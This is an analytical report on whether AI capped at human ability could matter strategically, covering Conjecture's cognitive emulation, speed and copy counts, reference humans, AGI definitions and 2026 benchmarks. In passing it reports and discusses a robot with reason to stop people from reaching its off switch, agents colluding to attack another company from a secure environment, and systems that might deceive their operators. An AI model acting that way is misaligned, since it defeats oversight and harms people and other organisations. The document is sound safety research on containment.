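# Can AI capped at human ability do enough to matter strategically?

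## The proposal to cap AI at human ability

A cap on AI at human ability is a limit, set by design or by law, that stops a system from doing anything a capable human could not do. People who work on AI safety have proposed such caps as an alternative to building systems far more capable than the people who run them. A capped system could still think faster than a person, run in many copies at once, and work without sleep. It is an open question whether these advantages are enough to transform an economy or to make the arrival of more advanced AI less dangerous, and whether they would undo the safety the cap is meant to provide.

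A capped system (or human-bounded system) is an AI system designed so that a single copy can do only what some human could do. An uncapped system is one whose developers set no limit on its ability.

### Why anyone would want a cap

Developers train modern AI models on data rather than writing them line by line. Nobody can yet tell from the billions of numbers inside a model how it will behave in a new situation. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, contrast this with ordinary engineering, where someone who builds a better aeroplane has usually understood aeroplanes better first. An AI developer can make a model more capable by adding data and computing power, without understanding it any better. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour co-founded Conjecture, the London company that proposed cognitive emulation, the most fully developed proposal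 considered here.

This ignorance matters more as systems become more capable. Overseers have a fair chance of noticing and stopping a problem when a system is no more capable than they are, but they may not have that chance with a far more capable one. Leahy gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee (*Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, Clearer Thinking podcast, 2023). The robot cannot fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch, even without malice or a will to live. The argument shows that builders cannot promise a very capable system will not go wrong, though it does not prove that such a system must. Events in 2026 were not reassuring. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents had been communicating and collaborating before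 they attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, from a supposedly secure internal environment.

Societies have always had to deal with human-level minds. Courts, auditors, employers and police forces work on assumptions about what one person can do. A fraud investigator can assume, for instance, that no single accountant forged ten million mutually consistent receipts over a weekend. If AI systems stayed within the range of ability these institutions already handle, the institutions might keep working. This report uses the term "safety bound" for the claim that a system is safe because its abilities stay within that range.

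### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's February 2023 post *Cognitive Emulation* gives the aim as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and an aligned system reliably does what people want. Conjecture thought a boundable system would be much easier to build than an aligned one, and a useful step towards it.

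Emulation in this plan means reproducing the steps of human reasoning, not the neurons. The builders would compose a system from simpler parts, and would minimize and keep track of what Conjecture calls "Magic", computation that works without anyone knowing why. The plan differs from the older idea of simulating a scanned human brain. A simulated brain would be as opaque as any other brain, so people who trusted it would be trusting the copying process. Conjecture wanted a system that people could inspect.

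The safety claim is that such systems would be "as safe as humans, for the same reasons". Conjecture's test is whether cognitive emulations could replace the humans in any arrangement without breaking it or drastically changing how it behaves. On this account, ordinary laws fail for advanced AI because they depend on unstated limits on what the regulated party can do, and nobody can guarantee that an uncapped system will stay within those limits.

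Conjecture's case for the human standard rests on familiarity, since people know the conditions in which human minds work tolerably well and the damage stays bounded. A footnote to the post denies that humans are inherently aligned, or that human thinking would hold up through, say, a hundred thousand years of self-improvement. One reader objected under the post that people do not know how to make human-level systems behave, and pointed to corporations whose leaders race to build dangerous AI. Another replied that food companies no longer knowingly put poison in food as a routine matter, which is an improvement on Victorian times. The objection is fair, but it applies to a stronger claim than Conjecture's. Conjecture's claim is more defensible, but it depends on the systems working at human speed and in human numbers, because people have experience of human minds only under those conditions.

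Conjecture meant capped systems as an interim step. It hoped to use them to end the acute risk period, when someone could build AI that escapes human control and nothing reliably prevents it. Capped systems would speed up research, including research on how to align much more capable AI, before anyone deployed the first AGI. Conjecture concedes in its post that this is a slower route to general intelligence. It compares the situation to chess, where AlphaZero, which learned the game by itself, is much stronger than Deep Blue, which needed a great deal of custom human work.

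Conjecture's later statement, *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), adds that the design avoids "autonomous agents or swarms" and keeps a human in the loop. It also says that success would replace the risk of the system pursuing its own goals with the risk of a person using it for harm.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how much of this was ever feasible, because Conjecture deliberately withheld most of the technical detail. One commenter called the post a list of desiderata with the "how" missing, which seems right. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was drawing to a close. Leahy is now US Executive Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit whose campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI. That would also cap AI's ability, but legislators would set and enforce the cap, and it wouldn't require a new way of building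 AI.

### One person into 1,001

In the podcast interview, Leahy says that a cognitive emulation should let its user function as 1,001 AGIs (the extra one is presumably the user), rather than as one AGI a thousand times smarter than a human. For safety, the most important consequence Leahy draws is that a cognitive emulation cannot invent any technology that John von Neumann could not have invented. Von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, is often used as the standard example of the ablest human mind, though which human should set the ceiling is a separate question. Leahy expects that some technologies are beyond anyone of von Neumann's ability and would be extremely dangerous, so a system that cannot find them is worth having.

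Spencer Greenberg, the host, questioned the phrase "no smarter than human" because Deep Blue already played better chess than any person and ChatGPT has taken in more text than anyone could read. Leahy agreed and said it would be better to describe the system as solving problems the way humans do. It would still be superhuman in some ways, for instance because it does not sleep.

Limiting a system's method rather than its results is a bigger change than it may look, because a machine that runs a human method for long enough might reach results that no human has lived long enough to reach. Leahy prefers to limit method because people can check it. Along with a piece of software, a finished cognitive emulation would give the user a trace of the reasoning that produced it, and the user could question any step. As evidence that this is possible, Leahy points to the ordinary computer. Nobody understands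 the whole of one, but every step from the transistor to the operating system can be explained in parts that a person can understand. Otherwise, the thousands of people who built it could not have worked together.

The 1,001 is in some tension with Conjecture's promise to avoid swarms. A person who directs a thousand minds cannot look closely at what each is doing, and the minds lose most of their speed if they wait for approval at every step. Conjecture has not published an explanation of how it would reconcile the two.

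### What the cap limits and what it leaves free

Four quantities describe how much thinking a group of AI systems can do. Reach is the hardest problem one copy can solve given ample time. Speedup is how many hours of human thinking one copy does in an hour of clock time. The other two are the number of copies running at once and the hours each copy works.

A hypothetical example of AI capped at human ability is 1,000 copies of a first-rate mind, each working around the clock at ten times human speed.

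| Quantity | Value in the example | Does the cap limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | That of a first-rate human | Yes |
| Speedup | 10 | No |
| Copies | 1,000 | No |
| Hours worked | 168 a week | No |

In this example, a single copy does 1,680 hours of human thinking in a week, while a full-time employee does about 40. The cap permits this because no copy has solved a problem beyond human ability.

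The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in the book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom uses that word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and describes three forms of it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, pass on the definitions:

- Speed superintelligence has the same abilities as a human mind and works far more quickly.
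- Collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose performance as a group, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates three forms of superintelligence with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster (speed), baking more cakes (collective) or baking better ones (quality). Capping AI's reach at human level rules out only quality superintelligence. A developer could still approach the other two forms by buying more and faster computers.

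Speed and numbers are not interchangeable, though. A group benefits from its size only to the extent that the work is parallelizable, meaning that many workers can do parts of it at the same time and usefully combine the results. Bostrom discusses this constraint in *Superintelligence* and allows that some problems might be solvable by a quality superintelligence, and perhaps by a speed superintelligence, but not by a collective one.

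Five years before Conjecture, Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed holding an AI's hardware to human limits. They would cap its operations per second at what a brain performs (at most about 10^17, by an estimate they cite from Bostrom). They would also restrict its memory, and they regard more than 10 gigabytes of storage as unsafe because an offline copy of Wikipedia would fit. They recognized that an AI with limited hardware could match humans in speed and still be superintelligent in quality, so they wanted limits on its software as well. Conjecture's plan, by contrast, addresses quality but not speed.

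Bostrom also uses the word "reach" in another sense. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, because each is especially good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually bring about the others. Indirect reach is a difficulty for a cap, because capped AI could still help build uncapped AI. Companies staffed by humans are already trying to build it, and if humans can do it, a thousand fast copies of a first-rate human mind presumably can too.

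### The dilemma

To matter strategically in this dispute, capped systems would have to make a large difference to at least one of the rate of economic growth, the balance of power (between states, between companies, or between people and AI), or the length of the acute risk period. One can change without the others. A country might double its growth with capped workers while the acute risk period continued unchanged, or even got worse if the same workers sped up research on uncapped systems.

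The case against a cap then runs as follows.

1. The cap fixes reach, so capped systems can gain importance only through speed, copies and hours.
2. If they are slow and few, they amount to some extra skilled staff, and they change little.
3. If they are fast and many, the group may be superhuman although no member of it is. The safety bound rests on experience with people at human speed and in human numbers, so it may fail.
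4. Meanwhile developers of uncapped systems keep advancing.

If all four hold, a capped programme risks being too weak to matter or too strong to be safe, and there is limited time to find out.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, though price and reliability will affect how much people use a given system. The second is plausible because the world already has many first-rate minds, so a few more would be hard to notice. It is less plausible for an organisation that has none, such as a small regulator facing a large AI company.

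Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. In its favour, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, since groups of humans have repeatedly got far with relatively small leads in technology and planning. Despite the hopes placed in capped systems, Leahy thinks a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience could probably destroy the world. On the other side, corporations are already more capable than any individual, and societies keep them under some control, though imperfectly. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for something much more powerful than current human groups. So the safety bound does not fail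 as soon as a group outperforms a person, and nobody has shown at what higher level of ability it would fail, if it does.

The fourth premise is not much in doubt at the end of 2026. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but also might not.

The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which capped systems do enough work to matter strategically but no more than existing institutions could handle safely. A cap is worth having if the least amount of work that would matter is smaller than the most that institutions could handle safely, and the four premises don't rule that out. Progress by uncapped rivals probably raises the minimum, since it takes more to make a difference in a world that already has stronger systems, so the range between the two amounts may shrink or vanish with time.

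The danger also depends on how the copies work, not only on how much work they do. A thousand copies that each search separate software for errors and cannot contact one another supply as much labour as a thousand that plan together, but they have far less opportunity to act as a single superhuman agent. The safe range could therefore be fairly wide for some uses and empty for others.

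## Which humans set the ceiling

A capped system can do only what some human could do, but this definition leaves open which human. A cap at the level of an average adult would rule out most medical and legal work. A cap at the level of the best specialist in every field would let one system match both the leading virologist and the leading hacker. People call both systems human-level, although no person has ever been a specialist in everything.

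### Five reference humans

The proposals and definitions in circulation rely on at least five different reference humans.

| Reference human | Meaning | What the ceiling permits |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Someone in the middle of the adult population on each skill | Routine office work and everyday advice |
| Trained professional | Someone who does a skilled job competently | The desk work of a nurse, lawyer or programmer |
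| Best living expert in one field | The ablest person now working in that field, with ordinary abilities outside it | Leading research in that field |
| Best human ever | One exceptional individual, such as John von Neumann | New theories, and major work in several fields |
| Composite expert | The best expert in every field, all in one system | All of the above, and problems that need several of those experts at once |

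A low ceiling makes AI much less useful. A thousand copies of a median adult could answer letters, but they would be little help in finding the errors in an operating system, which a thousand trained programmers could do. Open problems in AI safety probably require more than professional competence, since competent professionals are already working on them and haven't solved them.

A higher ceiling makes AI more dangerous as well as more useful. A system at the level of a competent biologist has roughly the same knowledge as each of many thousands of people, and regulators wrote laboratory rules with such people in mind. The best living biologist is one person whose colleagues know what they are working on, and no institution has experience with a thousand people of that ability working unobserved.

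The ceiling has to specify training as well as talent. Reach allows for ample time, and a median adult given four years can often become a nurse. If copies can study, a cap at the median adult may drift towards a cap at the trained professional, even if nobody changes the rule. The von Neumann limit, which Connor Leahy offered as a bound on what a cognitive emulation could invent, has the same problem. Von Neumann died in 1957, and a version of him who had learned modern molecular biology could presumably invent things that the historical one could not. Leahy's limit doesn't specify which version it refers to.

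Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed a test close to this standard. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Hassabis wants to know whether a system has reached that level, but for a capped system the test would mark the upper limit. A system that passed would already be at the ceiling, because one human did the same.

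### Why the composite expert is not a human

"Only what some human could do" can be read strictly or loosely. The strict reading requires one person who could do everything the system can do. The loose reading requires only that someone could do each task, and that person can differ from task to task. The composite expert exceeds the strict cap. It stays within the loose cap on any task that falls within a single field, which is probably why people so often take it for a human-level system.

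On tasks that need several fields together, it exceeds the loose cap as well. Among 100 fields there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and for most of these combinations nobody alive is at the top of every field. People also rarely excel at many mental abilities at once. If ten abilities were independent of one another, one person in 10^20 would be in the top 1% on all ten, and only about eight billion people are alive. Abilities do correlate, so the true share is much higher, but being the best in the world at all ten is far rarer than being in the top 1% on all ten.

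Suppose a pattern in how a protein folds matches a structure known only to specialists in an obscure branch of geometry. A biologist wouldn't know to ask about the structure, and those specialists don't study proteins. A team containing both might find the link, but only if one of them happened to describe the problem in terms the other recognized. A composite expert would have both pieces of knowledge in one mind and might see the match unprompted. Nobody knows how many valuable discoveries are of this kind. If there are many, a composite would be superhuman in quality, which the cap was supposed to rule out.

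Developers are likely to reach the composite ceiling by default, because they train general models on the written record of every field and nothing in that process limits a model to what one person could know. To get any of the other four ceilings, a developer would have to withhold data or remove skills.

### AGI definitions used as ceilings

Several research groups have defined human-level AI with some precision. Their definitions set the minimum ability a system must have to count as human-level, so they don't supply the maximum that a cap needs.

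In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) rank AI systems by percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, they count only people fluent in English. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better on the rest. A Competent AGI could therefore be superhuman at chemistry and keep its rating. They declined to specify what percentage of tasks counts as "most", though they expected it to be very high and probably short of 100%. Turning the scheme into a cap would require replacing "at least this good on most tasks" with "at most this good on every task",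 and few existing systems would meet that condition.

Their scheme also divides breadth into only "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this and proposed five degrees of generality. Breadth matters for a cap because a system that matches the best living expert in one field poses a very different risk from one that matches the best living expert in each of forty fields.

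Morris and colleagues think many of the concerns about extreme risks are most likely to arise at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system might deceive the people who run it. A system as able as von Neumann would be at least Exceptional, so by their account the ceiling that Leahy favours lies inside the dangerous range. They made this judgement in 2023 without measurements to support it, but it is a reason to doubt that a system at the top of the human range would be safe.

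Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, set a lower standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt psychologists' tests for people to cover ten equally weighted abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory. They explicitly exclude the composite, which they call a "superhuman aggregate". GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics, reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

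Adding up the ten scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a severe deficit in one faculty usually impairs a person as a whole, and it proposes varying the exponent p used to combine the scores. In a standard power mean, the combined score is the p-th root of the average of the scores raised to the power p. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities count for more, and at p = 0 (the geometric mean) GPT-5's single zero would bring its total to zero. A cap needs a very large p, which brings the result close to the highest score, because the danger comes from a model's strongest ability. Even that would not work on Hendrycks's test, because each ability can earn at most 10%. A model that only matches an educated adult in mathematics would get the same 10% as one that is better than every mathematician.

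Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, uses two standards. According to StationLM, a site that summarizes podcasts, he defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do at least the mental tasks people ordinarily manage. That is close to the median adult. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that his "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. No individual has excelled across that whole range, so full AGI looks like the composite. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so two systems that both get called human-level could be years of progress apart.

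Legg is stricter than Morris and colleagues about uneven ability. According to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, a system reaches minimal AGI when it no longer fails at mental tasks in ways that would be surprising in a person. Brilliance elsewhere does not make up for a surprising failure, but it does not count against the system either. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin 2026) reports that Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was too early to say AGI had arrived. His standard may explain why he could say this when AI was already doing extraordinary mathematics.

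DeepMind's newer scheme is probably the most useful of these for setting a cap, because it does not reduce a system to a single number. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing ten mental faculties separately and placing the system on the human distribution for each. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A regulator could set a level of human performance as the cap and see which faculties exceeded it.

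### Where real systems stand

No single human level describes existing AI systems. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (AFP, 2026, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, which places the systems level with the best of a highly selected group, at about the 99th percentile. But the contestants are school pupils, so the result shows only that the systems at least matched the best young problem-solvers. Because the contest has a maximum mark, the result can't show how far above them, if at all, the systems were.

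Other results from the same year go well past school level. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on paid freelance work, even the best score that Anthropic published in November 2026 left more than half of the projects below a professional's standard.

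Skill at AI research matters more for a cap than skill at contests, because a system good at AI research could help build an uncapped successor. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this skill, how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. It used eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, within 120 hours of clock time.

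For comparison, they recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same AI coder and the same budgets, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

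If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

Measured against the five ceilings, Opus 5.5 is above strong professionals on average, but the result doesn't show how it compares with the leading expert in a field. The baseline is a small composite, made from the best attempt on each task by people working in their own specialities. The best of two or three recruits is still unlikely to be the best person alive in the field. Results also vary widely around the average, and multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. The multiplier measures efficiency, which is only loosely connected with how far a model can get, since a model can match the expert's result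 in half the computing time and still be unable to improve on it.

Even within this one skill, models are better at some parts than others. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to work out what counted as progress, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by half or more. With so few tasks, however, the drop was not statistically significant.

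The models seem weaker at choosing what to study. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals fell well short, especially in their concrete approaches.

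That second comparison is biased against a model with better ideas than the human researchers, because such a model would also have failed to match what they published. The same problem affects a benchmark from Anthropic, which scores models by how often they agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Researchers agree with its answers about 77% of the time. A score near 77% would suggest human-level judgement, but a lower score could mean worse judgement or, less probably, better judgement. Tests of this kind can show that a system has reached the human range, but not that it has exceeded it.

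### Whether the cap must hold skill by skill

When abilities are this uneven, capping their average would do little for safety. A system that is very bad at judging research questions and better than anyone at breaking into computers could still have a human-level average. Morris and colleagues similarly warn that it may be dangerous for a system to acquire strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning. So the cap has to apply separately to each skill, or at least to each one that could do serious harm.

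If the ceiling applied to every skill, however, it would forbid the pocket calculator. Ordinary software has been superhuman at arithmetic and exact recall for decades. Morris and colleagues put calculators at level zero, "Non-AI", and list the chess program Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI. Few people regard either as a threat. An obvious fix is to compare the system with a human who has the usual tools. For testing, Burnell and colleagues similarly recommend giving human participants the same tools as the AI. This comparison also suits the safety bound, because courts and auditors already deal with people who use spreadsheets.

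The first of the repair's two weaknesses is that people's tools keep improving, so the cap rises with every product release. Once the usual tools include a superhuman AI, the ability of a person using them has no useful upper limit. TasteVal shows how quickly the cap can rise. Its human experts could not use AI to design experiments, but an AI wrote all their code. A workable cap would have to name the permitted tools, or fix a date and allow only the tools people had then.

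The other weakness is that a skill is more useful inside a mind than in a separate tool. A person with a search engine finds what they think to look for, but a system that has absorbed the whole literature can notice a connection nobody searched for. This is how the composite expert gets its advantage. Arithmetic seems safe to exempt from the cap, but recall is more doubtful, which makes Trazzi and Yampolskiy's old proposal to limit an AI's memory look less eccentric.

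A developer could instead set strict ceilings for a short list of dangerous skills, such as hacking, biological design, persuasion and AI research, and leave other skills uncapped. This seems to me the only version that developers could apply to present systems without dismantling them, but it depends on the list being complete. The developer would also have to restrict combinations of skills, since a system that matched the best living expert in each listed skill would still be a composite of several experts. It could, for example, build separate specialist systems, each with a high ceiling in one field and a low one elsewhere.

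### How a developer could tell

Showing that a system is still below a ceiling is harder than showing that it has reached one, because one success is enough to prove an ability, while a failure may only reflect a poor test. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A developer who had run only the standard test would have rated the model much lower.

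Human ability is also hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in their human sample, and noted that it is difficult to put error bars on a maximum. Measuring the rarest talent is nearly impossible, because a random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 0.1% chance of including anyone with one-in-a-million ability, and people who have died, such as von Neumann, cannot be tested.

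Unsolved problems offer a way around this. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. This is strong evidence that AI has passed the best living expert in mathematics. It is weaker evidence that AI has passed the best human ever, because a human might have been able to prove the hypothesis even though none had, and VentureBeat notes that people still supply the initial strategies in such work. This test also gives a late warning, since by the time a system solves a famous problem, it has already been above the ceiling for some unknown period.

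Conjecture would inspect an AI's methods instead of its results, but in TasteVal an inspector looking only for non-human methods would have found none. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and it found no invented components. All of the submissions tuned, combined or modified published techniques, as the human submissions did. Opus 5.5 used the same kinds of ideas as human researchers, yet it reached the experts' scores with less than half the computing time.

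A developer who wants to stay under a ceiling therefore needs a margin, and its size depends on the measure. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If tests are three months apart, a developer on that trend would have to stop at half the ceiling to avoid crossing it before the next test. The developer would have to stop even lower to allow for measurement error, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 spans nearly a factor of four. The quality of the models' final results has grown more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, which is about 15% in three months. If the ceiling were set on that quality, the developer could go to roughly 87% of the limit. Both trends come from successive models by several companies, and a single training run could produce a larger jump.

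## What faster thinking adds

The cap leaves speedup free, so the simplest way to get more out of a capped system is to run it faster. Take a single copy with the reach of a first-rate human. Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the blogger Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes at length, is a simulated brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed it would need only seconds for a book and an afternoon for a doctoral thesis. At a million times human speed it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, which is about right, since eight hours times a million is 913 years. Bostrom adds that a dropped teacup would seem to the 10,000-fold mind to take several hours to reach the carpet. (A fall of one metre lasts about 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter is nearer the mark.)

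At a far more modest speedup of 10, one copy of the AI could finish a four-year doctorate in just under five months and a forty-year career in four years, if it worked the same hours as a person and never had to wait for anything. Over forty years, it would do four centuries of work, more than any human has ever spent on a problem. It is unclear whether four centuries of thought by one mind would achieve anything that forty years would not.

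### Whether speed can turn into quality

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the best-known reason to doubt how much speed alone can add in the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it would not, because a dog has no language or mathematics and extra time supplies neither. *Superintelligence 5* notes that Bostrom uses a similar comparison to explain quality superintelligence, in which a mind of higher quality might differ from a human's as a human's differs from an animal's.

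The dog example shows that faster thinking is not always better thinking, but it doesn't show that this is true of people, and there is a respectable argument that it isn't. In 1936 Alan Turing defined computation by describing what a clerk does with pencil, paper and fixed rules. A person with unlimited time and paper can therefore carry out any computation that a digital machine can. If a superintelligence is a program, a patient human could work through it by hand and get the same answers, which no dog could do. On this view there is a single threshold, humans are already past it, and greater minds differ from theirs only in speed and memory.

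In practice, doing the arithmetic by hand would take far too long. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from 2024 or earlier, estimates that a leading language model of the time needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word). A clerk who did one operation a second without sleeping would need between 3,200 and 32,000 years per token. A tenfold speedup would reduce that to 320 years at best, and Bostrom's millionfold speedup would reduce it to between one and twelve days. Human working memory holds only a handful of items, so the clerk would also have to read from or write on paper at nearly every step. The work would require great patience, and even a clerk who slipped only once in a million steps would make at least 100,000 errors per token.

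A clerk with unlimited time who made no mistakes could still follow the rules without understanding them. The argument therefore shows that a human can run a cleverer program, but it doesn't show that the human can come up with the ideas the program produces. Somebody also has to supply the program. A capped system facing an unsolved problem doesn't have a better mind's rules to follow, and if it did, running them on a computer would amount to building an uncapped system.

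Without such rules, the system has to search. Suppose that each step of an argument has b plausible continuations and that a mind has time to examine N lines of argument. The depth d it can search is then

d = log N ÷ log b

and a speedup of k adds log k ÷ log b to that depth. With b = 10 and N = 10^12, the mind can search 12 steps deep. Thinking ten times faster adds one step, and thinking a million times faster adds six. If better judgement let the mind dismiss seven of the ten continuations at a glance, it could search 25 steps deep at the original speed. Speed adds to depth, while judgement multiplies it.

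People break a long problem into smaller results and prove them one at a time, rather than searching blindly. A tenfold speedup then lets them prove ten times as many results of the same difficulty in the same time. But someone has to see which smaller results are worth proving. For the hardest problems, this is often the missing step, because dividing the problem usefully depends on a concept that nobody has yet. Extra speed helps much less until someone finds that concept.

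Human-level minds can develop new concepts, since humans invented algebra, calculus and quantum mechanics with much the same brains as their ancestors. This is the best reply to Vinge's suggestion that a dog's mind would not reach human insights however fast it ran. But those inventions took thousands of years, many people and a lot of contact with the physical world, and nobody knows how far one mind would get alone in the same number of subjective years.

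### What extra time does for chess players

Chess is unusually good for measuring the value of thinking time, because players have numerical ratings and play at many speeds. A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of about 64%. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search in Time-Constrained Expert Problem Solving* (1996), Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon studied exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight strong opponents at once. Kasparov had a fraction of the usual time for each move, yet performed only about 100 points below his tournament level.

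If playing six opponents at once left the player a sixth of the usual thinking time for each game, each doubling of that time was worth about 40 Elo points. A tenfold speedup would then be worth about 130 points, enough to score 68% against an otherwise equal player. This is a rough figure from one exceptional player. It also comes from cutting thinking time below the normal level, and adding time beyond that level may help more or less.

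Other studies support this. In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (2003), Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to count grandmasters' serious errors, and found about seven per 1,000 moves in rapid games and about five in slow ones. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Bruce Burns found that results in five-minute games, which allow less than 5% of the normal time, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall ratings. Most of the difference between strong and weak players comes from what they recognize within seconds. More time helps both play better but seldom changes which of them is stronger.

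Chess programs have gained much more from computing power. A commenter under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recalls that in 1997 programs on ordinary computers were rated 2400 to 2500, while Deep Blue, on a supercomputer, was about as strong as Kasparov, who was rated near 2800. The commenter argues that the ordinary programs would have been stronger than Deep Blue if given long enough for each move. So a machine with crude judgement can match a champion by searching more, at least in a game with fixed rules, where winning takes no new concept. Because reach allows for ample time, such a program already had a champion's reach, and faster hardware only let it play at that level within the length of a game.

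### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is the most prominent result for examining the question of speed and quality. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independently written checkers accept it.

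As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed no new type of mathematics, according to Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. Before the proof, in March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas (quoted in Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). After a very early look at the proof, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it appears to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast human project that links number theory with the study of symmetry. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis (2026)* divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood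 transformations of it. The estimate strings together about √x copies of a construction called a theta lift, where x is the size of the numbers under study.

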